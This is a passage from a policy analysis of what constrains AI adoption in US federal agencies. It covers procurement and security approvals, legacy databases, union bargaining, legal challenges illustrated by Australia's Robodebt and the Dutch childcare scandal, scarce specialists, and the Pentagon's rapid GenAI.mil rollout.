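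GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and warns that they do not represent federal purchases in general. The auditors kept the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, sorted them into six groups, and then checked that all five recognised each group. This method is therefore part of the reason all five agencies report all six problems. The two-year figure comes from VA's leaders, who said a contract can take that long. GAO did not time the 13 purchases from request to deployment, so the figure is better evidence of a bad case than of an average.

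The traditional timetable is one of the six problems. The others are a shortage of technical experts, unclear rights to data and intellectual property, poorly defined requirements and contract terms, difficulty in testing, and unpredictable cost. The nearest real counterpart to the imagined claims tool is VA's Automated Decision Support, which uses AI to assess veterans' benefits claims. It ran into several of these problems. Its managers lacked the expertise to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. They also found VA's standard security clauses inadequate for protecting veterans' information and had to work on stronger ones.

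Two other purchases ran into problems because their contracts left something out. FEMA bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial images, but did not secure the rights it needed to share the results with state governments. The Defense Department started Maven, which picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Here too, speed weakened the government's control over the vendor, because officials could not enforce the weekly deliveries they needed. They are writing performance requirements into the follow-on contracts.

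GAO's four recommendations address a narrower problem. None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned from buying AI. In January 2023, for example, VA retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although VA has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO recommended that each agency collect such lessons systematically and share them through an online repository that GSA runs. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Better records should keep agencies from repeating mistakes and could supply ready-made contract clauses, but they would not shorten the budget cycle or VA's year of approvals.

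### Two security approvals

The vendor of the claims tool would probably run it on its own cloud servers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves the security of such services for the whole government, so that once a vendor has passed one thorough review, the next agency can rely on it instead of repeating the work.

A vendor that has not been through FedRAMP must prepare a large package of evidence. Traditionally, it has also needed an agency to sponsor it and has often built a separate version of its product for government. A newer track, FedRAMP 20x, is meant to remove the need for a sponsor or a separate version. Officials at GSA, NASA and VA told GAO for its 2025 review of generative AI that the time needed for FedRAMP approval had delayed their purchases of commercial products. GAO adds that a vendor's unfamiliarity with federal purchasing can lengthen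 the delay, but it does not say how long the delays at these agencies lasted.

FedRAMP approval covers the vendor's service, but the agency remains responsible for how it uses that service. If a tool handles disability claims, which include medical evidence, the agency has to decide who may log in, which records the tool may read and where its answers go. An agency official reviews the whole arrangement and signs an authorization to operate (ATO), formally accepting the remaining risk. OMB's April 2025 purchasing guidance requires agencies to obtain an ATO before they deploy an AI system. Overseers then have a named official to question if the system leaks data.

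Both approvals fit AI badly because they describe a system at one moment. In responses to a White House request for comments, which Brookings reviewed, companies complained that FedRAMP relies on a single package of evidence at the start, and that an ATO follows from one assessment and typically has to be redone after a major change. AI vendors replace their models often. Each time, the agency can assess the new version and fall behind, or treat it as a minor update and run a model that nobody has reviewed.

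Assessors also do not yet have well-defined, universal tests for AI because the services vary so much, NIST officials told GAO. An AI system's results can also become less reliable while the software stays the same, a problem known as model drift. The claims tool might start to misread applications after a new form or a change in the law, and a security assessment from the year before would not reveal the problem. GSA repeatedly tests the models on USAi, its shared chat platform, against the same set of tasks, partly to find out whether newer versions justify their often much higher prices. Repeated testing suits AI better, but it requires continuing work from experts whom agencies already find hard to hire.

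### Permission to ask the public

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get OMB's approval before it sends the public certain forms, surveys or other requests for information. Congress wanted to stop agencies from burdening people with questions. The agency has to publish its plan, take comments and then wait for OMB. Brookings estimates that this takes six to nine months.

The claims tool does not need new clearance to read forms that the agency already collects. It would need clearance if the agency added questions to give the model better information, or surveyed claimants to find out whether the tool had treated them correctly. Developers usually improve AI products by asking users what went wrong, changing the product and asking again. Because clearance can take up to nine months for each new survey, the agency could ask about once a year. The law that causes this delay also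 gives outsiders an early look at part of the tool, because the public notice describes what the agency wants to know.

### How long the whole path takes

The table sets out what the sources document. The third column shows which steps can overlap.

| Step | Documented time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | About 18 months before the fiscal year | First, unless the agency already has money |
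| New contract under the FAR | Up to 2 years, including up to 1 year for approval | Preparation can overlap with the budget request |
| FedRAMP | Delays at three agencies, length not given | Before the agency buys, if the vendor applies early |
| ATO | No duration given | Once the agency knows how it will set up the system; must finish before deployment |
| Paperwork Reduction Act clearance | 6 to 9 months | Once the questions are ready; can overlap with the purchase |
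| Connection to databases | Depends on the age and design of the database | Mostly after the award |

If the agency needs new money, the process takes at least 18 months, and the agency can finish that quickly only by doing nearly all the other work while it waits for the money. If it waits for the money before starting on the contract, and for the contract before drafting its questions, the steps with known durations take 51 months in total. An agency that put the claims tool into its plans in April 2027 would finish those steps between October 2028 and July 2031.

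Neither end of that range includes extra time for the ATO or the database work. The upper end also assumes every step goes slowly and nothing overlaps, which competent managers would avoid. Two to four years is a reasonable estimate for a new system that handles sensitive records and needs a new contract. An agency with spare funds, an existing contract and an approved cloud product could avoid the three longest waits and might finish in months.

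### Connecting to old databases

The claims tool is of little use until it can read claimants' records, and agencies keep many of their most important records in legacy systems, which are old systems still in use that are costly to change or connect to. For *Information Technology*, a July 2025 review, GAO auditors asked 24 large agencies to each name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernize. They scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and cost, and selected the 11 with the highest scores.

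Those 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to operate and maintain. Eight used outdated programming languages such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer programmers know. Seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without modernizing. The ages are those of the systems, not the machines they run on, so buying new computers does not solve the problem. One of the Treasury's tax systems, for example, was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware had been in place for six months.

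GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons but published the agencies' progress. Three of the 11 systems had complete modernization plans, six had partial ones, and the systems at Defense and Energy had none. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems that GAO considered most critical in 2019, and the Department of Health and Human Services did not expect to finish modernizing its system until 2035. Planned dates can also slip. The IRS had aimed to replace the Individual Master File, its 60-year-old record of individual taxpayers' accounts, by 2030. It then moved staff to other priorities and suspended two essential parts of the work, and by January 2023 the completion date was unknown, according to an earlier GAO report with the same main title, *Information Technology*.

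VA's health record system, VistA, shows how slow and expensive it can be to replace an old system. It has run for more than 30 years, and VA has been trying to modernize it since 2001. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026), testimony to a House committee on 2 September, describes three abandoned attempts before the current one, which began in 2017. VA chose a commercial product from Oracle Health that the Defense Department was already installing. VA had committed $13.84 billion to the programme by early 2025, and an independent estimate from 2022 put the full cost at $49.8 billion, including 15 years of upkeep.

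VA plans to finish about 170 sites by 2031. It had installed the new system at six by the end of 2024 and planned 13 more for 2026. Even if all 13 succeed, VA will have to finish the remaining 150 or so at about 30 a year, more than twice the number planned for 2026. Users at the first sites complained about patient safety and reliability, and VA stopped most installations for over a year to make repairs. It still has not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations or given Congress an updated cost estimate. The 2031 date is therefore doubtful. Yet the Defense Department finished installing the same product across the military health system in 2024, seven years after it started, so such a replacement is possible within a decade.

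An AI tool does not always have to wait for an old system to be replaced, but how hard it is to add depends on what it needs from that system. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies one of GAO's unnamed tax systems as the Business Master File, which processes records in batches. A tool that reads such a file gets the data as they stood after the last batch, which may be good enough for choosing which returns to audit next year. Out-of-date records are a bigger problem for a tool that answers a taxpayer's question during a phone call. Writing a decision back into the system is harder still, because a mistake changes somebody's official account.

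The IRS uses machine learning in a central part of tax administration, even though it has one of the oldest collections of computer systems in government. Its *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027 describes the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which more than 60,000 employees use every day to act on taxpayers' accounts and send updates back to the master files. The IRS was still defining the roadmap and scope for modernizing that system. The same plan describes the Return Review Program, which uses machine learning to detect fraudulent refund claims in real time and is the agency's main defence against identity theft in individual returns. The program combines data from several sources in its own database, which the IRS now plans to move to a newer platform.

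### The same obstacle in Britain

Britain offers a useful comparison because its departments do not work under the FAR, FedRAMP or the Paperwork Reduction Act. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses each, while 70 percent were piloting or planning uses. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that an estimated 28 percent of central government systems counted as legacy in 2024. Of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems, 21 still had no funding for repair or replacement.

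The British figures, like many of the American ones, come from officials' own answers, and the survey dates from 2023. They still suggest that old systems and a lack of money could keep many American projects at the pilot stage even if Washington repealed its three most criticised procedures.

### Which uses the rules slow most

An official who opens a public chatbot in a web browser bypasses almost everything in the table, because the agency doesn't buy anything, connect anything or ask the public any questions. But the chatbot has no access to the agency's records. GAO found that GSA and Homeland Security let staff use commercial generative AI only with publicly available information, and VA forbids them to enter sensitive VA data into public web tools. A caseworker could ask a chatbot to simplify a published leaflet but not to summarise a claimant's medical file.

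A chatbot that an agency provides for internal documents requires more. It needs a contract, a secure cloud service and an authorization to operate (ATO), although the agency can often use an existing contract or one of GSA's discount deals. One authorization can then cover tens of thousands of employees. The chatbot does not need to update an old database or collect new information from the public, which helps explain why most of the largest agencies could offer chatbots to thousands of staff while many of their other AI projects remained unfinished.

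The claims tool needs all the security and database work, and often a new contract and new money. If the agency classes it as high-impact, it must also pass tests and an impact assessment before deployment. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by Forethought, expects convoluted purchasing, outdated IT and high security needs to keep slowing government down, but allows for exceptions if AI adoption becomes a top national priority. The large chatbot deals came after she wrote, so government has moved faster on access than her evidence suggested. Her case is stronger on integration, given the number of pilots in the inventory.

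Some AI bypasses the hard steps because vendors add it to software an agency already uses. GSA bought a system for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot GSA had not asked for. Such upgrades reach officials much sooner than a new purchase would, but GAO warns that contracts without terms on AI expose agencies to unexpected costs and declining accuracy. If the agency decides the new feature is not a major change, it may not repeat the security assessment. Years of software updates could therefore bring AI into an agency's routine decisions without any purchase that an auditor would recognise as an AI project.

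The rules also affect the uses that worry Rozenshtein unequally. His asylum-scoring model would need applicants' files and probably a link to an old case system, so it would face most of the same delays as the claims tool. A tool that checks documents against the president's orders, like the two at the Administration for Children and Families, needs only text the agency already holds, much of it in modern office software. An agency could add such checks to an authorized chatbot long before it could automate its benefits decisions, so the president's control over officials could grow while services to the public changed little.

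## Union agreements, legal risk and cautious staff

Even with the money, the contract and the security approvals for its claims tool, the benefits agency would still need caseworkers willing to use it and managers willing to take responsibility for its mistakes. The caseworkers' union may ask to negotiate first, and claimants who lose their benefits may sue. Any of these people could slow the project, however quickly the agency bought the tool.

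### What an agency must bargain over

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 gives most US federal employees a narrower right to bargain collectively than private employees have. Federal unions may not strike, and the act reserves many decisions to management, including the agency's budget, its organisation and who does what work. An agency may choose to negotiate over the technology it uses, but a union cannot force it to. The union therefore could not veto the claims tool.

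The union could bargain over the consequences. Before an agency makes a change that has more than a trivial effect on working conditions, it must notify the union and, if asked, negotiate over how to carry out the change and how to treat the employees it harms. For the claims tool, the two sides might discuss training, daily case targets, and whether managers may use the tool's logs to discipline staff. If talks stall, federal mediators step in, and then a panel appointed by the president can impose terms. The law sets no fixed time for this process. President Biden told agencies in 2021 to negotiate over technology as well, but President Trump has revoked that order.

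German federal employees elect staff councils, which have more power over some technology. An agency needs the council's consent before it introduces equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and German courts also apply this rule to equipment that could monitor them, even if it wasn't designed to. That covers much of the software that records what each user does. If the council refuses, the dispute can go to a conciliation board. Because the rule is meant to prevent surveillance of employees, it gives the council little say over whether a tool treats claimants fairly.

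In January 2024 the works council of a private company, which operates under a similar rule, asked a Hamburg labour court to stop the company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The council lost, largely because employees used the chatbot in a web browser with their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did. A chatbot that an agency supplied and monitored would probably need consent.

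### Technology clauses and the evidence of delay

Public-sector agreements dealt with new technology long before generative AI. The American Postal Workers Union's agreement with the US Postal Service requires at least 90 days' notice before the service installs major new equipment. In Canada, federal agreements with the Public Service Alliance require at least six months' notice of technological change that would significantly alter employees' jobs or conditions. The German federal government and its unions signed an agreement in 2021 that offers retraining, a comparable post and pay protection to employees whose work changes because of digitalisation. These clauses are broad enough to cover many AI systems, but none lets a union refuse the technology.

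Notice periods of three to six months would add little to the two to four years the claims tool might need anyway, because the agency could give notice while it waited for its contract. Negotiations can take longer, but it is hard to find well-documented cases in which a collective agreement stopped or seriously delayed an AI system in a US federal agency.

The nearest federal precedent, which did not involve AI, dates from the late 1990s, when the Federal Aviation Administration was replacing the radar displays in its terminal control centres. Controllers and technicians objected that the new screens were hard to use safely, and the agency redesigned them with the help of their unions. The full system arrived several years late. Software problems also contributed to the delay, and the objections may well have prevented accidents.

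A teachers' union in Houston stopped an algorithm through a lawsuit. The school district had rated teachers by their pupils' test scores, using software from a private company that kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Texas law bars school districts from bargaining collectively with teachers, so the union could not have achieved this through a collective agreement.

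The federal record also contains evidence that unions do not greatly slow AI adoption. The inventory grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when unions still represented more than half of federal employees, though some of that growth came from better reporting. The IRS used a machine-learning system to detect refund fraud for years while it had a contract with the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU).

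### The March 2025 order

The 1978 act lets a president exclude an agency from collective bargaining if its primary work is intelligence, investigation or national security and bargaining would be incompatible with national security. On 27 March 2025 President Trump used this power unusually broadly, removing bargaining rights from about two thirds of the federal workforce, according to an August 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A second order that August excluded more agencies.

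Unions sued, arguing among other things that the president was punishing them for criticising him. District judges blocked the order in several cases, but appeals courts lifted or paused most of those injunctions. In the NTEU's case, the appeals court held in May 2025 that the union's injuries were speculative, because they would arise only once an agency ended a contract. Nine agencies have since sent termination letters, according to a later union filing reported in FedScoop's *Federal union projects to lose ‘tens of thousands’ of members*. About half the employees the union had represented work at those agencies.

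The government's largest win came on 26 February 2026, when the federal appeals court in San Francisco threw out an injunction covering 21 agencies. The court amended Judge Bress's opinion, *Am. Fed’n of Gov’t Employees v. Trump* (2026), in June. The ruling affected nearly a million employees, according to MeriTalk. Two weeks before the ruling, the Office of Personnel Management had told the agencies covered by the orders to end or modify their union contracts and report their progress every month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM directs agencies to move forward with ending collective bargaining* (2026). The share of federal employees in a bargaining unit had already fallen from about 56 percent to 38 percent during 2025.

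The unions have done better at VA. In March 2026 Judge Melissa DuBose ordered the department to restore its contract with the American Federation of Government Employees. VA did so within days but went on denying employees its protections, and government lawyers argued that an order to reinstate a contract did not oblige VA to honour it. Federal News Network's *VA reverses course, restores union contracts following judge’s rebuke* (2026) reports that the department changed its position after criticism from DuBose. In May an appeals court left the contract in place but paused her separate requirement that VA comply with it, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court upholds order reinstating VA’s union contracts* (2026). By 20 November DuBose was accusing VA of "subverting" her order, but *Judge: VA is “subverting” court order in union case* (Wagner, 2026) reports that she could not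 modify it while its scope was before the appeals court.

After a judge restored union rights at the Bureau of Prisons in the autumn, at least one prison refused to recognise its union local, according to Wagner (2026, *Bureau of Prisons is the latest agency ordered to reinstate union rights*). The bureau has since appealed. In November the administration asked a federal judge in California to dismiss a challenge by six unions (Brill, 2026, *Trump Allowed To Ban Federal Unions, Administration Argues*).

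In December 2025 the House voted 231 to 195 to cancel the March order and protect the contracts in force before it. Twenty Republicans voted in favour, but Government Executive (2025) rated the bill's chances in the Senate as poorer. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it. The House also added a provision to halt the order to last year's defence bill, but the Senate removed it. This year's defence bill again includes an amendment restoring union rights at the Defense Department, according to *CALL: Restore defense workers’ union contracts* (2026), a campaign page of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

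Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats from January, according to National Law Review's *On the Clock?* (2026), but they would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. An amendment to a defence bill that the president wants to sign may therefore be more likely to become law than a separate bill.

The order is strong evidence that a president can quickly weaken a constraint on the executive, but much weaker evidence that AI adoption will speed up, because there is little sign that union contracts were slowing it. Comparing agencies that lost their contracts with those that kept them might settle the question, but the inventory's changing rules would make the comparison unreliable.

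The order may matter more for oversight. The AFL-CIO argues that unions help employees report waste and abuse without retaliation. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a caseworker who notices that the claims tool is rejecting valid claims would be safer reporting it with a union's support. If the order makes such reports rarer, auditors and journalists will learn less about automated systems, even if agencies don't adopt them any faster.

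### Laws for challenging an automated decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives a claimant who loses her disability benefit a direct legal ground for objecting to the tool. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A national law can authorise such decisions but must include safeguards.

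An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. American agencies have more discretion, as their use of the high-impact label showed.

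The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so claimants rely on older law. The Constitution's due process clauses require notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away certain benefits. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside a decision that an agency cannot reasonably explain. An agency would have a weak defense if its only explanation were that the model had produced a low score.

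Under a 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act, an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching two sets of computer records must normally verify it independently and let the person contest it before cutting a benefit. The act also restricts when agencies can share personal records, and plaintiffs have used it to challenge DOGE's access to agency data.

People can use most of these rights only after an agency has acted, and a claimant may not know that software was involved. In 2011 Idaho's Medicaid programme adopted a new formula that cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. They sued the next year, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal judge did not rule that the method violated due process until 2016.

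### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government's scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, known as Robodebt, went much further. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual figures. The system compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had reported. If they differed and the person did not supply better evidence, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

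A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, claiming unemployment benefit only while she had no work. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so the system would calculate a debt she did not owe. She could disprove the debt with payslips, but the claim might concern work she had done years earlier.

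Officials had previously checked discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers, and had opened about 20,000 such cases a year. At its height, the automated system opened about 20,000 a week. The software was much simpler than today's advanced AI, but it increased the number of cases by removing the staff time that each one had needed. According to the oversight-lag argument, more capable systems will have the same effect.

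The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the warnings back to 2014, when government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. The government began a pilot in 2015 and automated the process in 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and since the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other claimants had little chance of learning about this one. Ministers stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

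Robodebt therefore ran for more than three years after full automation, and for 32 months after Carney's ruling. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

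Taxpayers paid those costs, and the people who received false debts were also harmed. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A later inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

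### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score, and that the official received no explanation of it and so had no way of telling why the model had selected a family.

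The law made the consequences of being selected much worse. If parents made a mistake on a form or failed to pay a small part of the childcare fee, the administration could demand a whole year's benefit back. Many families received bills for tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A fairer model would still have left families exposed to that rule, so the algorithm was only partly to blame for the scandal.

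The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of more than 200 families in August 2017, but the tax administration kept using the risk model, introduced in 2013, until 2020. A parliamentary inquiry then blamed the administration, ministers, legislators and judges, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent, and the total cost has run to billions of euros. The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million, which only moved money from one part of the state to another.

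### Why legal risk came too late

Both governments became more careful afterwards. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022 and gave its data protection authority a role in supervising them. Australia's government accepted in principle the Royal Commission's call for a clearer legal framework for automated decisions. A manager in either country who proposes an automated fraud check must now expect hard questions about its legal basis, and may well decide the project isn't worth the trouble.

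But legal risk did not stop either government from adopting its system. The budget benefits were immediate, and Australia's ministers expected Robodebt to recover more than A$1 billion. The cost of losing in court was years away and fell on a later budget. The people harmed were mostly poor, and few could pay a lawyer. In Australia, cautious officials did raise the legal problem, but their superiors went ahead.

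This weakens premise 3 in the cases that matter most. Scholars who fear an oversight lag worry about leaders who are determined to act, and Robodebt suggests that such leaders can override legal caution for years. Known scandals probably understate how often legal risk stops bad systems, because no court case or inquiry records the times a department's lawyers quietly talk it out of one. Even so, a constraint that fails when leaders are determined is poor protection against the dangers Rozenshtein describes.

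### Scarce specialists and hesitant managers

Managers who want to use AI lawfully need people who can test it, and federal agencies have few of them. Brookings examined more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016 and found that just under 3 percent mentioned AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 percent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such listings. Listings are an imperfect measure of staff, since one can lead to several hires or none, and some data scientists who work on AI applied for jobs that did not mention it. The listings still indicate how recently agencies began to look for this skill.

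The second Trump administration then cut the federal workforce. At least a quarter of the AI listings had been posted since the start of 2024, so many of the people hired were probably still on probation, which can last up to three years and makes dismissal easier. Brookings could not tell how many of them left. It found only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. The administration has also created the US Tech Force, which brings in specialists for two years. They may leave before a system like the claims tool is in service, if it takes as long as the purchasing rules suggest.

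Vendors can fill part of the gap, but an agency without its own experts has trouble choosing a vendor, as VA did with its benefits tool, and judging what the vendor tells it.

Other employees could use AI but are unsure whether they are allowed to, like the State Department employee who asked about StateChat. Tsipursky, the consultant who told that story in FedScoop, distinguishes this uncertainty from the fear of losing one's job or the professional skill that gives one's work meaning, and from doubts about whether a tool is accurate or keeps data safe. He bases the distinction on his consulting work, not on a survey of federal staff, so it does not show how common each reason is.

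Incentives also favour caution. A manager who tries a new tool and exposes private records may face an inspector general, a congressional letter and a newspaper story, while one who keeps the old process faces none of these, even if claimants wait for months. Technologists who had scaled up pilot projects told Brookings that a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment had been important. White House directives under both Biden and Trump had also given some of them cover.

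### How much clear permission removes

Permission works best when staff are unsure what they are allowed to do. A short list of approved tools, with examples of what staff may and may not enter into them, can reach every employee in a day. The Pentagon's rollout of its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, suggests that a large organisation can act quickly once its leaders want it to. Backing from senior leaders also makes managers less cautious, because they can point to an instruction if the tool fails. Clear permission and this backing probably explain much of the rapid growth in access, and more of both would raise use as well.

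Permission to use AI helps much less when staff fear that AI will replace them, and being given permission may make that fear worse. Brookings suggests that the administration's explicit link between AI and job cuts, made through DOGE, could add to hesitancy. Government Executive reported in October 2026 that the chief executive of the IRS had promised staff an "AI-first IRS" that would make them more productive, after the agency had cut more than a quarter of its headcount the year before. An employee who heard that speech knows that her leaders want her to use AI, but she also has reason to wonder whether she would be training her replacement.

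An order also cannot create specialists. A director can hire faster, pay contractors or borrow staff from another agency, but all of these take money and months, and the private sector usually pays more. The law stays in force whatever a director says, although a leader who is willing to lose in court can ignore it for a time, as Australia's ministers did. Permission lets an agency proceed without giving it expertise, so it may lead to worse systems rather than fewer. The head of the benefits agency could tell every caseworker tomorrow to follow the claims tool's recommendations, even if nobody on her staff knew how to check them.

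## Rapid rollouts since 2023 and who can lift each constraint

On 9 December 2025 the US Defense Department began giving a commercial chatbot to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors through a new platform, GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, says only 80,000 people there used AI that month. By the end of August 2026 the department counted 1.7 million users. No other rollout is stronger evidence against premise 2, that governments adopt new technology slowly.

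### Counting GenAI.mil's users

The launch surprised many staff. A pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their computers, and at least one senior army official wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sent a memo telling everyone in the department to log in immediately and use AI every day. By early February, every military branch except the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had made GenAI.mil its main AI platform.

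Officials have given several counts of users and described them in different ways.

| When | Number | How officials described it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | "AI users" |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million | Users |

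A Pentagon official gave the February count in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave the spring count, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Michael gave the December and June figures in a talk covered in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

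Counts of "unique" or "discrete" users normally include everyone who has logged in at least once, so they can only rise. Michael's claim about daily use is hard to reconcile with Glassman's count. If 1.5 million people used GenAI.mil every day in June, nearly everyone who had ever tried it must have become a daily user within weeks, along with some 300,000 newcomers. Michael's 1.5 million is more likely another running total. The department has not given a separate figure for daily use.

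Even as a total, the number is large. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, divides it by a workforce of 3.5 million and gets about 43 percent. Other reports put the workforce at about three million, so the August figure is either 49 or 57 percent of staff, depending on the workforce estimate.

The starting figure of 80,000 probably leaves out some people who already used AI at work. Rogelberg describes it as the number using commercial tools, but the military branches also had chatbots built for their own staff, such as NIPRGPT, which the Air Force is now replacing with GenAI.mil. Some of the 1.7 million had therefore used AI at work before, so the headline increase of 1,775 percent exaggerates the change.

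The growth has also slowed. About a million people joined in the first eight weeks and about 600,000 in the next seven months, which suggests that the order and the pop-up produced a wave of log-ins, followed by slower adoption. All these figures come from the department, which has an interest in reporting high numbers, and officials have not published error rates with them. Glassman said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers. About 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, roughly 3 percent of the users Michael counted.

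### What the 100,000 agents do

In the spring, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began releasing agents built on GenAI.mil. Two weeks later, according to Glassman, staff had made 100,000 of them. That is about 28 times the number of AI uses that civilian agencies listed in their 2025 inventory, but one of these agents can be just a chatbot with standing instructions and a few documents for one job. Officials have not said how many are still in use.

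Most of the examples concern paperwork. Michael mentioned job descriptions and reports to Congress. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), a person familiar with OpenAI's work said staff could build repeatable workflows for tasks such as filling in travel forms. In under three months, the Army built a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

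A few agents do more specialised work. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, said his team had built one with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division that cut a 100-hour task to 15 hours. Another cut the time to write an incident report for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These examples may not be typical of the 100,000, because Hetrick was describing his own team's work and his team uses other military platforms as well as GenAI.mil.

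O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about agents that would carry out government policy themselves, including work that human officials might refuse. A tool that fills in a travel form does far less than that. GenAI.mil has expanded access very quickly and is used a good deal, but the public examples contain little evidence that it has been integrated into decisions about people outside the department.

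### Why it spread so fast

Michael's explanation is that people had not known where to find AI, what they could use it for or what the rules were, "so we just blew through that." Earlier rules had differed between the military branches, and disputes over data and purchasing had held several branches back. The new platform replaced this with one clear instruction from the top. It also put the tool on computers that staff already used, and many staff knew chatbots from home.

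Pressure on staff also helped speed adoption. Glassman said that the department had lost some very good people through the government's resignation programme and that the war with Iran had added to everyone's work. He described staff as "pressurized to use" the tool. A department with fewer people and more to do may adopt AI quickly even if the results are mediocre.

The department had also done the slow work of contracting beforehand. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, so Google's Gemini was ready when Hegseth gave his order. Officials said in December that the other companies' models would soon follow, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August, almost nine months later, even though Hegseth and Michael were pushing for speed. Both models had to clear Impact Level 5, the department's security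 standard for sensitive but unclassified information.

Computing capacity is another limit. Michael said that the department needs more of it before it can expand to more demanding uses. Secret work cannot run on an ordinary commercial cloud, so the department has to build or buy separate systems for it. Congress has to approve the department's request for close to $30 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them.

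The department did not expand its internal checks at the same rate. The Vanguard USA's *GAO: Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs* covers an October 2026 GAO report on the department's Responsible AI Division, which helps other offices apply the department's ethical principles. GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Most of the posts were empty when GenAI.mil passed its first million users. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

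### Cheap deals and a shared platform

No single secretary can order a rollout across the civilian agencies, so GSA worked to lower the price and reduce the paperwork. In August 2025 it announced an agreement that gave each agency ChatGPT for $1 for a year. Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Anthropic's Claude also cost $1, though reports differ on whether that was per agency or per user. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

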